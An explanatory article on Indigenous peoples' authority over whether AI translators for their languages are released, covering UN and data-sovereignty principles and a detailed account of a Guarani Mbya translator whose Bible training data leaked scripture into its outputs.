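# Indigenous community authority over the release of AI language tools

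## What is being decided, and the rules communities bring to it

Indigenous community authority over AI language tools means that a people decides whether anyone may publish a translator, speech recogniser or synthetic voice for its language. Communities claim this authority, and in a few places they exercise it. The claim has become more pressing because the tools are now easy to make. A small team can build a translator for an endangered language from a few thousand sentences, which it can take from printed books without involving any speakers.

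Suppose a team has built a translator for a language with 6,000 speakers. It more or less works, but the team has trouble judging its mistakes because none of them speak the language. Colleagues elsewhere want a copy, and researchers in the field usually put finished models online for anyone to download. The question is who may publish this one.

The law ordinarily lets the team that built a language tool decide whether to release it, provided the team has respected the copyright in its texts. For nearly thirty years, Indigenous organisations and United Nations bodies have been writing rules under which the decision belongs to the people whose language it is. Their general position, called Indigenous data sovereignty, is that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, including recordings and texts in their languages. Very few of these rules legally bind companies.

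### How a team gets a translator out of 3,000 sentences

About 6,000 people in southern and south-eastern Brazil speak Guarani Mbya. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator built for the language by a joint project of IBM Research and the University of São Paulo. The team began with an existing German-to-English translator that has 315 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Its makers had trained it on about 28 million pairs of translated sentences, plus more than 500 million pairs in which one sentence was a machine translation of the other.

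The team then fine-tuned the model, which means continuing its training on a small new dataset, in this case 3,155 Guarani Mbya sentences paired with English translations. Researchers call such pairs parallel data. For each pair, the model predicts the English sentence piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the human translator's wording more probable next time. The model's knowledge of German is of no use here, but it can already produce grammatical English and line up one sentence with another, so the new pairs only have to supply the link from Guarani Mbya. That link was missing before fine-tuning, when the model's scores on Guarani Mbya were close to zero.

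The 3,155 pairs came from short stories, school texts and a dictionary, mostly from the linguist Robert Dooley's collection. The team was also working with a Guarani Mbya school at the time, but the method does not depend on working with a school. Pinhanez and colleagues count 169 Indigenous languages in the Americas with between 1,000 and 100,000 speakers, and judge that these languages have enough written material for translators and similar tools.

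For most such languages, the largest body of parallel text is the New Testament. It has about 7,000 verses, and the verse numbers largely match each sentence to its translation. The same team found New Testaments in 39 languages, nearly all of them Brazilian, and assembled 188,033 verse pairs with English. Guarani Mbya alone had 7,310, more than double the yield of the stories, school texts and dictionary. Rikbaktsa had 4,270, though the 2010 Brazilian census found only ten people speaking it at home on Indigenous land.

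Missionaries produced this abundance of translated scripture, Jesuits in the early colonial period and Evangelical churches over the past hundred years. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, describe how SIL International, a faith-based organisation, translated the Bible in the twentieth century with the aim of changing the cultures it worked among. They add that many of these communities were already Christian, while in others, including one to which the lead author belongs, the translations caused conflict between neighbours. The easiest text to obtain may therefore be the text a community least wants its tools to reproduce. Words or ideas from the training texts can turn up in translations of unrelated sentences, which researchers call contamination. A Guarani Mbya translation tool with Bible verses in its training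 data, for example, inserted some into folk tales.

### The points at which a people can decide

Publication comes late in a series of steps, and a community can make a decision at each one. How much the community can change by reconsidering later varies a great deal.

| Stage | What the community can decide | What it can do after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Whether outsiders may record speakers, copy archives or gather text from websites, and for what purpose | Demand return or deletion, though copies in other hands are out of reach |
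| Training | Which texts go in, scripture included, and what the tool is for | Demand a new model trained without the disputed texts |
| Testing | Who tests, with which sentences, and how good is good enough | Stop the tests |
| Hosted service | Who may use the tool, and on what terms | Have the operator correct it or switch it off |
| Open weights | Whether anyone at all may download the model | Nothing that reaches the copies |
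| Later changes | Whether an earlier yes covers a new version or a new use | Refuse the next version, where the tool is still under someone's control |

Communities have the most choice in the early stages, but these have often already passed. A community can put terms of use on its website and block programs that harvest text, but it can do little about a dictionary that a university press printed in 1985. If the raw material is already in libraries, the community may first hear of the project when the team has a model to show.

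A hosted service runs on its owner's computers. The user sends a sentence over the internet and gets a translation back, without receiving a copy of the model. If an elder points out that the tool gives an insulting word for "widow", the operator can fix it that week for every user at once. The operator can also limit who has an account or shut the service down. But these measures don't change translations that people have already copied into leaflets and web pages. The control also belongs to whoever runs the computers, which may be a company with no particular duty to the speakers.

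With open weights, the owner publishes the file of parameters. For a model of 315 million parameters, the file is a little over a gigabyte, about the size of a film. Anyone can download it, run it on an ordinary machine without contacting the owner, fine-tune it on other texts and post the result under a different name. If the owner later deletes the original page, the copies still work, and the owner cannot make anyone install a correction. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it means finding the offender, who may live in another country, and paying for a lawsuit. The owner also cannot remove a single story from a published model, because its influence is spread across millions of parameters in every copy. A community that publishes open weights therefore gives up any later decisions about that version of the tool.

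Part of the case for releasing models openly is that it gives communities more power. A community that can download a model can run and adapt it without a company's permission, and can keep using it if the company loses interest. A developer can provide the same advantage without publishing the model by giving the file only to the community.

Two recent sets of working rules respond to this difference. Under a practice they call damage containment, Pinhanez and colleagues release neither data nor models, even to other AI researchers, and test or deploy prototypes only with the community's express permission. In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US non-profit, published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* with Aidan Pine of the National Research Council of Canada. They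 tell companies not to release models or data as open source without clear consent from a community language authority, the person or body that a community recognises as able to decide on matters of its language. They also ask that consent be maintained throughout the project and checked again before anyone distributes a model, its training data or synthetic speech.

### Consultation, consent, shared decision-making and veto

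The terms developers use for involving a community differ in who makes the final decision. Consultation means the developer asks, listens and then decides. Consent means the developer proposes a step and takes it only if the community agrees. Shared decision-making means both must agree before either takes a step. A veto lets the community stop a project or a release even if the developer objects.

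The Soravi, an invented people with 6,000 speakers and a language council, illustrate the difference between publishing a model's weights and hosting it. A university lab has built a Soravi translator and wants to publish the weights. In testing, the council noticed that the tool uses a word reserved for the dead in everyday sentences about relatives who are away from home. The council does not want the weights online but would accept a hosted version for its schools.

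A lab that has promised consultation can hold two meetings, record the council's objection, correct the sentences the council complained about, and still publish the model weights without breaking its promise.

If a lab has promised to obtain consent, it must first explain what it proposes, including the fact that nobody can recall published weights, and then wait while the community's council deliberates in its own way. Suppose the council rejects publishing the weights but approves a service for schools. The lab then runs only the school service. If a hospital asks to buy access a year later, the lab has to go back to the council, because the earlier approval was for schools.

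Under shared decision-making, the weights also stay private, and the arrangement looks much like plain consent until the council wants to move faster than the lab. If the council wants the translator in the health clinic by next month, and the lab refuses because it thinks the error rate is too high for medical use, the council cannot proceed alone. But the council has helped choose the test sentences and write the terms, whereas under plain consent it would have been responding to someone else's proposal.

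A community's veto matters most after it has approved a release. Two years later, for example, a newly elected council might find that pupils are copying their homework from the service and no longer asking their grandparents for words. If the council ordered the service shut down, the agreement would require the lab to comply even if it thought the decision was a mistake. To enforce such a veto, the council needs either a contract it can take to court or physical possession of the only copy of the model. If the model's weights had been released openly, the lab could not carry out the order because others could have copies.

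### The UN Declaration and the argument over a veto

The most widely cited of these rules is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007 (United Nations, 2007). Four of its articles are relevant to an AI translator.

Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages, oral traditions, writing systems and literatures. Article 31 recognises their right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and the intellectual property in them. Article 11 requires States to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without the people's free, prior and informed consent. Article 19 requires States to consult Indigenous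 peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain that consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

Articles 13 and 31 fit language tools imperfectly. Article 13 names languages but does not mention a right to control them. Article 31 gives peoples a right to control their cultural heritage, and its examples include oral traditions and literatures but not languages. That list is open-ended, so a people can reasonably argue that its language is part of its cultural heritage, but it has to make that argument to claim control over a translator. Article 31 more clearly covers a translator trained on folk tales than one trained on a phrase book.

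Developers who followed the four articles as a standard would get a people's agreement before using its stories and recordings, and would leave that people in control of what others make from them. The legal duties in the articles fall on States, and the General Assembly proclaimed the whole text as "a standard of achievement". The articles bind a company only where a State has written them into its own law or its contracts. Treaties on the subject have a similar limit. Mager and colleagues trace the right to consultation to a 1989 convention of the International Labour Organization, which directly binds only the States that ratified it.

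Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a standard that recurs through the Declaration. It means agreement that a people gives without pressure, before an activity starts, with full information and through its own institutions. Each condition applies when a developer releases a tool. "Free" means the developer cannot make a school's computers conditional on consent. "Prior" means consent must come before the developer publishes the model weights. "Informed" can be hard to achieve, since Pinhanez and colleagues found it very difficult to explain to communities how AI is built. Pine and the two organisations also warn that companies may demonstrate their tools in English, which gives a council little evidence of their quality in its own language. The last condition obliges the developer to find out who has authority to give or refuse consent, because a friendly speaker on the project team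 may not have that authority.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an advisory body, set out its view of the standard in its study *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). A dispute over a project in North Dakota helped prompt the study, but the Expert Mechanism chose to cover State and industry activities that affect culture as well as those that affect land. The Native American Rights Fund (NARF), a legal organisation in the United States, describes the study as guidance for States that is neither exhaustive nor definitive.

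Readers of the Declaration disagree about whether FPIC amounts to a veto. Those who say it doesn't point to Article 19, which requires States to consult "in order to obtain" consent. On their reading, consent is the purpose of the consultation, so a State that consults in good faith and is refused has done its duty and may go ahead. Article 32, on projects that affect Indigenous land, has nearly the same wording. By contrast, under Article 10 no relocation "shall take place" without consent, and under Article 29 States must ensure that no one stores or dumps hazardous materials on Indigenous land without it. They argue that these two articles would hardly need such outright prohibitions if consent carried a veto everywhere.

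Those who think free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) does amount to a veto argue that people who cannot refuse have not been asked for their consent, and that a consultation whose outcome is already decided only notifies them. They can also point to two articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples: Article 3, on self-determination, and Article 11, under which taking a people's property without its consent is wrong even if meetings were held first.

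The narrower reading of Article 19 seems to fit its wording more naturally. This matters less for a translation model, because Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures, and a lab that posts a model has adopted neither. A justice ministry that brought the model into its courts would be in a different position. Article 11 is closer to the case and stricter about consent, but it offers redress after the event, whereas a veto applies beforehand. Restitution is close to meaningless once weights have been published. The best argument for a true veto over publishing weights may be an analogy with Articles 10 and 29. The Declaration is firmest about acts that are very hard to reverse, and publishing weights is one of them. The analogy does not extend to a hosted service that the operator can switch off.

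### OCAP, CARE and the Los Pinos Declaration

In 1998, nine years before the UN Declaration, the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada drew up a more concrete standard, the principles that became OCAP: Ownership, Control, Access and Possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. The community may seek control over every stage of research that affects it. It must have access to data about itself, wherever they are held, and it decides who else may have access. Possession is physical control of the data, which a community can use to defend its ownership.

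The committee's first draft left out possession, the P in OCAP. For AI tools, possession may be the most useful of the four principles, because it turns an argument about rights into a question of where the files are. A developer who takes OCAP seriously will ask, before release, whose computers should hold the recordings and the model. If they are on the community's computers, nobody can publish the model without the community's consent.

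OCAP does not bind a company on its own. The First Nations Information Governance Centre says it is not a doctrine or a prescription, and each First Nation may interpret it in its own way. Communities have given it force by passing their own privacy laws, setting up research review committees, and signing data-sharing agreements. The Centre also trademarked the name after finding that researchers were misrepresenting the principles. OCAP belongs to First Nations specifically, so a lab that applies it to a Māori or Guarani project is using a standard those peoples did not write.

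The CARE principles are an attempt to state something similar for Indigenous peoples everywhere. Indigenous and allied scholars drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, and the Alliance published them in 2019. The letters stand for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. The drafters had in mind the open-data movement and its FAIR principles, which hold that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These are all properties of data, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, argue that they leave out the people the data describe and the purposes the data serve.

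Two of the four CARE principles, authority to control and ethics, apply most directly to release. Under authority to control, Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take an active part in decisions about data that others hold. Under ethics, Indigenous peoples themselves must weigh the benefits, harms and possible future uses. A lab that released a tool based only on its own risk assessment would fall short of CARE even if the assessment was correct.

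The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) clarifies two points that matter for language tools. CARE applies to data collected in the past as well as to new projects, so it covers old dictionaries and missionary texts. It is also a minimum, and where a people has its own rules, those come first.

CARE has no means of enforcement. Carroll and colleagues describe high-level actions for research, government and institutional settings, and the early adopters they name are the Research Data Alliance, the Smithsonian Institution and the Open Data Charter, none of which is a technology company. Because CARE is about data, a company can also reply that a model's parameters are no longer anybody's data. Pine and the two organisations address this for their own readers by asking that community collaborators own the models outright, along with the data.

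The Los Pinos Declaration deals specifically with languages. According to Language Magazine's *Nothing for us without us*, more than 500 participants from 50 countries, including ministers, Indigenous leaders and researchers, adopted it at a two-day meeting that UNESCO and Mexico organised in Mexico City. The meeting took place in February 2020 to prepare for the United Nations' decade of Indigenous languages, 2022 to 2032. The declaration's leading principle is "Nothing for us without us". UNESCO's *Making a Decade of Action for Indigenous Languages* states that Indigenous peoples are to take part in consultation, planning and implementation on the basis of FPIC "right from the start of any development initiative". By that standard, the team with the finished translator should have consulted the community before starting to build it, not just before publishing it.

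The text is softer on technology, at least in UNESCO's *Revised Draft Los Pinos Declaration* (2020), which dates from two weeks after the meeting. The participants recommend consulting communities on whether to take up a technology, but consultation does not give communities the final decision. The draft also favours open science policies, and educational materials under licences that let anyone reuse and adapt them. Both a developer who wanted to publish a Soravi translator with open weights and the council that wanted to stop him could find support in it.

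Los Pinos is a set of non-binding recommendations, so its effect so far comes from people who choose to adopt it. Pinhanez and colleagues, for instance, name "Nothing for us without us" as the principle that guided their project.

### Why copyright does not do the job

Copyright binds companies, but it protects only particular works, such as a recording, a dictionary or a translation of Mark's Gospel. Each work has an identifiable first owner, usually its author or the author's employer, who can sell the right or give it away. In many countries, the right expires fifty or seventy years after the author's death. Copyright does not protect a language itself, which has no author or date of completion, so anyone may use its words and grammar.

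A developer building a translator would license a missionary Bible from its publisher, and a dictionary generally from the linguist who compiled it or the press. The speakers who spent years supplying the linguist with sentences often have no right in the dictionary. The oldest recordings lose protection first, though they may hold the voices and ceremonies a community feels most strongly about. A developer can therefore clear every copyright and break no law without ever talking to a speaker of the language. For this reason Pine and the two organisations want companies to explain how they get consent from copyright holders and, separately, from Indigenous communities.

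The First Nations Information Governance Centre says OCAP exists largely because no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information. New Zealand comes closest to an exception. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, notes that the law there recognises the Māori language as a taonga, a treasure, that belongs to the Māori people. But she finds that Māori lack enforceable rights over collective intellectual property, that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law, and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Some communities elsewhere attach digital labels to archive recordings that state their conditions of use. The labels have no legal force, but they help archives that want to follow those conditions.

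Communities are left with contracts. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has written its own Kaitiakitanga licence, and anyone who wants to connect to its language software must sign a legally binding agreement that prohibits uses such as surveillance and the mining of Māori data. Companies sign because Te Hiku has something they want and cannot get elsewhere. A team that already has copies of a New Testament and a dictionary has no such reason to sign, and whether it asks anyone before publishing depends largely on what it thinks it owes the speakers.

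## A Guarani Mbya translator that produced Bible phrases

The IBM Research and University of São Paulo team thought it owed Guarani Mbya speakers a lot, but it still had to decide whether to train its translator on scripture. Its stories, school texts and dictionary had yielded 3,155 training pairs. Adding New Testament verses, which came from missionary work, would triple that number. The team built the translator with and without the verses. In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) found that Bible text improved the translator even on sentences with no religious content. They also found possible traces of the Bible in about one in twenty outputs.

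The researchers call the New Testament "culturally toxic" data. In machine learning, toxic data is training text that can make a system produce undesirable or offensive output, and the usual example is abuse copied from the web. They added "culturally" because the harm depends on the setting. The book is sacred to millions of people, including many Indigenous Christians.

### What went into the translator

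Of the everyday sentences, 1,022 came from short stories, 245 from school texts and 2,230 from the examples in Robert Dooley's dictionary, used with his permission. After removing duplicates and stray symbols, the team set 300 pairs aside for testing and trained on the rest.

Only the stories came with an English translation. The other two sources had Portuguese translations, which the team put through a commercial machine translator. About seven in ten of the English sentences are therefore machine output, and some contain translation errors. One test sentence reads "the pernilongs bit the one who was sleeping", where "pernilongs" is a half-translated Portuguese word for mosquitoes.

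The Bible data consisted of 188,033 verse pairs in 39 languages. The team held back the Gospel of Matthew for testing, which left 162,225 pairs for training. Of these, 43,869 were in ten languages of the Tupi-Guarani family, and 6,340 were in Guarani Mbya itself.

The team treats the dictionary as clean data and the Bible as toxic based on their contents. The two texts differ less in their origins, since SIL International, which translates the Bible, holds Dooley's dictionary in its online archive.

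### Nine models, two tests

All nine models began as the same German-to-English translator. The team left one untouched for comparison and fine-tuned the other eight on different mixtures of data. It then scored every model on the 300 everyday sentences and on 970 verses of Matthew.

The scores were BLEU and chrF, two automatic measures of how closely a translation matches a reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the reference. chrF does the same with short sequences of characters, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still gets partial credit. Both range from 0 to 100, and neither measures meaning. One reference in the test reads "one day he went to the woods again". A model produced "one day he went again to the woods", which is a good translation but scored 46 on BLEU and 76 on chrF.

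| What the team fine-tuned the model on | BLEU, everyday sentences | chrF, everyday sentences | BLEU, Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Guarani Mbya scripture | 7 | 20 | 24 |
| Scripture in 10 related languages | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| Scripture in 39 languages | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Everyday sentences only | 11 | 25 | 3 |
| Guarani Mbya scripture, then everyday sentences | 15 | 32 | 11 |
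| Scripture in 10 languages, then everyday sentences | 14 | 29 | 7 |
| Scripture in 39 languages, then everyday sentences | 15 | 31 | 8 |
| Guarani Mbya scripture and everyday sentences at once | 15 | 32 | 28 |

A model trained only on Guarani Mbya Bible verses did worse on everyday sentences than one trained only on a dictionary, even though it had twice as many training pairs. It translated "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you" and "long ago there lived a giant" as "there were two men in the crowd". Domingues and colleagues published fifteen of its outputs and found something biblical in every one.

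Scripture does help as a supplement. The two-step models, which trained on scripture first and everyday sentences afterwards, beat the dictionary-only model by between about 16 per cent (a rise from 25 to 29 on chrF) and 36 per cent (a rise from 11 to 15 on BLEU). Training on both at once gave the best average scores, about 30 per cent above the dictionary-only model. Domingues and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the both-at-once model and the two-step ones, although Pinhanez and colleagues, describing the same experiment, report that it did significantly better than some of them. The verses presumably help because they contain a lot of dialogue and ordinary grammar, such as pronouns and verb forms.

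The improvement is real but small in absolute terms, and it could also come from more everyday sentences. The team also trained the dictionary-only model on 500, 1,000 and 1,500 pairs, and its scores rose almost in a straight line with the number of pairs. Going from 1,500 pairs to the full 3,155 added 3 BLEU points and 5 chrF points, while adding 6,340 verses to the full set added 4 and 7. On average, each everyday sentence raised the scores nearly three times as much as each verse. If the straight line continued, which is a guess, about 2,300 more everyday sentences, roughly as many as Dooley's dictionary supplied, would bring the same gain as all the verses.

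Adding the other 38 languages brought no benefit. Domingues and colleagues note that multilingual models are also harder to arrange, because someone has to persuade peoples with little historical connection to put their languages into the same model.

### The fourteen suspect outputs

Scores could not reveal whether the Bible was leaking into the translations, so the team read them. For the both-at-once model they went through all 300 everyday test outputs, compared each one with its reference and looked for words such as "Jesus", "cross" and "disciples". Where a phrase sounded suspicious they sometimes searched the internet for a matching verse. They marked 14 outputs as possibly contaminated, or 4.7 per cent. Two of the 14 contained the word "Jesus". Four of them look like this:

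| Guarani Mbya | Model's output | Meaning, from the reference translation |
|---|---|---|
| ha'e vy je ojuka jevy mboapy tapi'i. | he killed three of the jesus, | he killed three tapirs |
| ha'e rã je ipy jevy oja. | once again he washed his feet. | but his foot got stuck as well |
| enhoẽ eme yaku tyrã pa remoakỹmbaxe vi tupa? | do you not untie the strap of your sandals or sandals? | don't spill the tea, or do you want to soak the whole bed? |
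| yvyra kyxĩa 'y | small tree with adjective subordinate prayer; | sawing cable |

The first output gets the killing and the number three right but leaves out the tapirs. The second keeps the foot. A plausible explanation is that the model falls back on the English most common in its training data when it has no good match for a Guarani Mbya word. Two-thirds of its fine-tuning sentences were Bible verses, which often mention washing feet, and it went through them 100 times.

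The translation "He killed three of the jesus" scored 61 on the automatic metric chrF, nearly twice the model's average, because most of its characters match the reference. A team that looked only at scores would have counted it among the better translations.

The fourth output probably has nothing to do with the Bible. Portuguese uses *oração* for both a prayer and a grammatical clause, and *oração subordinada adjetiva* is the ordinary term for a relative clause. The commercial translator most likely translated *oração* as "prayer" in a grammar note from the dictionary. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 14 have a questionable connection to the Bible, and their list also includes "a bagel of dust".

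The count of 14 could also be too low. It leaves out "then he took hold of the indian in the sky", which the same model produced for "he grabbed him by his arm". The Bible-only model had turned that sentence into a journey up to heaven. Biblical-sounding phrases can also appear by chance. The dictionary-only model, which had no scripture in its fine-tuning data, once produced "has a lot of faith in him". To find out how often this happens without any Bible text, someone would have to read all 300 of that model's outputs in the same way, ideally without knowing which model produced them.

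Domingues and colleagues count Bible phrases in the output of the both-at-once model only. The two-step models scored about as well on everyday sentences but much worse on Matthew (11 against 28 for the Guarani Mbya pair), which suggests that the second round of training overwrote some of what they had learned from scripture. They may well produce fewer Bible phrases. A community choosing between the two approaches would want the count for the two-step models before any other number.

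### What 4.7 per cent means for a reader

People translate letters and stories more often than single sentences. If each sentence has a 4.7 per cent chance of contamination and the errors are independent, a 20-sentence text has about a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one contaminated sentence (1 − 0.953^20). If only the two outputs naming Jesus count, the chance is about 13 per cent.

Errors are probably not independent. A story with a tomb-like cave may set off several, while a shopping list sets off none. For the same overall error rate, clustering means that fewer texts contain errors, but those texts contain more of them.

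A rate measured on 300 sentences is also imprecise. The usual 95 per cent interval for 14 out of 300 runs from about 2.8 to 7.7 per cent, which gives the 20-sentence text a 43 to 80 per cent chance of containing at least one contaminated sentence. If only the two clear cases are counted, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.4 per cent.

These intervals account only for chance in which sentences ended up in the test. The test sentences came from the same stories, school texts and dictionary as the training data, so the model had seen many of their words before. A pupil's text message or a clinic's leaflet would contain more unfamiliar words. If unfamiliar words cause the model to produce Bible phrases, it would do so more often in ordinary use than in the test.

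### Most errors had nothing to do with the Bible

The dictionary-only model avoided Bible phrases but still translated poorly. Pinhanez and colleagues put it into their writing assistant for a Guarani Mbya school, then had people rate its 300 test outputs by how useful they would be to someone who knows the language and wants help with writing. On a seven-step scale from "near-perfect" to "very wrong", they report that about 40 per cent of the outputs were very wrong and another 26 per cent were incorrect or mostly incorrect. About 28 per cent could be used after substantial correction, and only 7 per cent were fit for use without a person checking them.

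In a 20-sentence text from the dictionary-only model, a reader should expect about eight sentences that are very wrong and one or two that are right. A 20-sentence text from the both-at-once model would contain, on average, one sentence with a possible biblical trace. The team did not report how many of the both-at-once model's sentences were right or very wrong. Its higher scores suggest it would do somewhat better, but scores are a rough guide. In *Human Evaluation of the Usefulness of Fine-Tuned English Translators* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and Nogima, 2024), human ratings and BLEU scores agreed only about 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

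Taking scripture out of the training data does nothing about the 40 per cent. Better data might help. Pinhanez and colleagues say their largest gain in accuracy for another language, Nheengatu, came from correcting errors in training sentences by hand. Domingues and colleagues suggest a filter that would block outputs containing typically biblical words, which they expect to catch the obvious cases but not all of them. A filter for "Jesus" would block two of the 14 outputs, but it would also prevent a Guarani Mbya Christian from translating a sentence about Jesus.

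Biblical errors can also be harder for readers to notice than plain errors. One dictionary-only output describes a hunter who went "to kill two coatis, one of whom was a shotgun", which will not mislead anybody. The biblical error "Once again he washed his feet" is good English and quite believable, and a reader who does not know Guarani Mbya cannot tell that the original was about a foot getting stuck.

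### Models that stored whole verses

The problem was worse in the many-language models. In a separate experiment, which Pinhanez and colleagues summarise, the team fine-tuned two base models on scripture alone. From each base model, it built 39 translators for one language each and one translator for all 39 languages. The two kinds had about the same average score, but the scores of the 39-language translators varied much more from sentence to sentence, and the team looked for the reason.

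The team tested the models on sentences from their training data and plotted the scores. The single-language translators' scores formed one broad hump in the middle range, as expected from an imperfect translator. The 39-language translators' scores had an extra peak at the perfect score. For those verses, the model was retrieving English text it had stored instead of translating, which the team calls "rogue memorization".

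The translator produced Bible phrases because its training data repeated each English verse once for every language that had it, so up to 39 different sentences shared the same English translation. The model could reduce its errors most easily by memorising the English verses and learning just enough of each language to recognise which verse to produce. Rephrasing the English so that these sentences no longer shared a single translation reduced the problem.

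There is reason to distrust good results on scripture. The team tested the translator on Matthew, which shares many passages with Mark and Luke, both of which were in the training data. A model that had memorized Mark's account of the loaves and fishes would have something close to the answer for Matthew's. A developer could therefore show a council high scores on Bible verses even if the system cannot translate a request for a doctor's appointment.

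### Four rules for containing a model

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues had written their rules for such models a year earlier, in *Balancing Social Impact, Opportunities, and Ethical Constraints of Using AI* (2023). The paper described a language model trained on Bible translations in 51 Brazilian Indigenous languages, plus Portuguese, Spanish and English. The model correctly identified a text's language about 95 per cent of the time. The team called it a "monster" and listed five ways in which making it had arguably broken the ethical guidelines for work with Indigenous peoples. They had involved no Indigenous community in the decision to build it or in the technical choices. They had no permission from the peoples whose languages they used. The training data were texts of a religion associated with colonisation. They did not know whether anyone needed or wanted the tools that might follow.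 They had not considered who would govern the model, or discussed this with Indigenous leaders.

They also defended it. Before asking communities for time, effort and expertise, they wanted evidence that they had something to offer. Setting the guidelines aside could make sense, they argued, if the team put damage containment in place. The four actions, in their later and fuller wording, are these:

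1. Everyone who handles the data knows the ethical problems and the danger of releasing it without authorisation. In 2023 this included constant reminders that nobody should ever use the model in an actual tool.
2. The team does not release the data or the models publicly, or even to other AI researchers.
3. The team tests or deploys prototypes only with the community's express authorisation, because they may produce inappropriate or offensive language.
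4. The team tells the communities and other stakeholders that the data and models exist and what is wrong with them, and sets up protocols for controlling the data.

The third action gives a community real power, because nobody tests the tool on its members without its agreement. The fourth matters almost as much, because a community cannot object to a model it has never heard of. But all four are promises the team made to itself. IBM keeps the files, and no contract or outside body ensures that the team keeps its promises.

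The second action already allows exceptions. Domingues and colleagues invite researchers who want to check their results to request the data and code "under strict conditions". This is reasonable, since results that nobody can check are not worth much, but it is still a form of release.

Another team could also rebuild the contaminated translator without contacting IBM. The verses came from two public websites, the base model can be downloaded, and the published paper gives the training settings. Containment is worth doing, but it controls only IBM's own copy and cannot give a people control over translators for its language.

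### Who decides how much is too much

Domingues and colleagues see their job as identifying the problem, measuring it, explaining it to the communities and suggesting ways to reduce it. They then intend to wait for the communities' decision and respect it. Where a community urgently needs a translator, they suggest deploying the both-at-once model with ongoing monitoring, but only for members who clearly understand the risks. They advise against releasing it as a general tool, especially for non-Indigenous users, because it might misrepresent the culture and cause offence. For general use, they think it safer to deploy the dictionary-only model and improve it gradually with data collected with permission.

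This is a sensible division of labour, and better than most developers offer. Whether it lets the communities decide depends on what information they get and what options they have.

The 14 sentences would be more useful to a community meeting than a percentage. A group of speakers could read the Guarani Mbya originals beside the tool's translations in ten minutes, and they might well disagree with the researchers about which sentences matter. The researchers searched for English phrases that sound biblical. A speaker might care more about a wrong word for a spirit or a relative, which a search for "disciples" would not find.

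A community would also need facts that the experiment did not produce, such as a count for the two-step models and a human rating of the translator actually on offer. It should be told that about 2,300 more everyday sentences would probably improve the translator as much as the Bible does, because a school or council might decide to collect them rather than accept the Bible to get a better translator.

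Technical analysis cannot determine an acceptable rate. A rate of 4.7 per cent may be tolerable when a fluent teacher uses the tool to draft a worksheet, but not when a museum uses it to translate Guarani Mbya stories into English for visitors. A community can therefore set limits by use rather than by rate. It might permit the tool in classrooms but forbid it for published tales, or refuse it altogether. The researchers' own advice already depends on who the users are. Pine and the two organisations suggest that communities ask technology companies who takes part in weighing benefits against risks, how the company acts on what those people say, and how it checks that the speakers it works with have a mandate from their community.

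The IBM team's rules settle the first of these questions for testing and release, but not for training. Pinhanez and colleagues consider it acceptable to use Bible data in contained laboratory experiments without a community's agreement, and require explicit agreement only for a system that will be deployed. So the communities have the final say over models that the researchers chose to build. They can refuse all nine, but the rules don't give them a way to order a different one.

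Domingues and colleagues promise not to share the data or models publicly without the clear acceptance of the Guarani Mbya-speaking people, but it is harder to say who can give that acceptance. The team's partner was one community, Tenondé Porã, which is home to a minority of the speakers. That community asked the team to suspend the school project. When the study appeared, the team still planned to explain the contamination to the communities.

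### Why a Bible phrase is worse than other mistakes

A developer might reasonably ask why producing "Jesus" instead of "tapirs" should be worse than producing "shotgun" instead of another animal's name, since both are wrong and the user can ignore both.

Domingues and colleagues quote Chris Mato Nunpa, a Dakota author, who describes the Bible as a tool of colonisation that worked alongside the exploitation of Indigenous peoples in the United States. They also draw on the linguist Bruna Franchetto, who has written about "orthographies of domination", the spelling systems that missionaries' translations established for Indigenous languages. The problem therefore extends beyond stray phrases, because a translator trained on missionary texts works best for people who spell as the missionaries did.

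The translator's errors repeatedly drew on biblical language, which points to contamination rather than random error. In one test sentence, a character sees something like a man open a door in a rock cliff, but in the translation a stone comes out of a tomb. In another, a being called the "claw-man" takes somebody home to be a spouse, but the translation has him bring that person to life. The tool turned Guarani tales into something closer to the Easter story, doing by accident what missionaries did deliberately when they set out to replace one set of stories with another.

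The problem is worse because this model translated Guarani Mbya into English, so its errors would reach outsiders reading what Guarani people had supposedly said. Few of those readers could check the translation, and some would be pleased to find Christian language in it.

A weakness of this argument is that the researchers report no Guarani Mbya opinion on the 14 sentences. To establish how Indigenous people feel about the Bible, they rely mainly on writers and scholars from elsewhere, such as Mato Nunpa, who is Dakota. Some Guarani Mbya speakers may be Christians who find the errors merely silly, and others may well find them worse than the researchers do.

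### The case for using scripture, and the decision to leave it out

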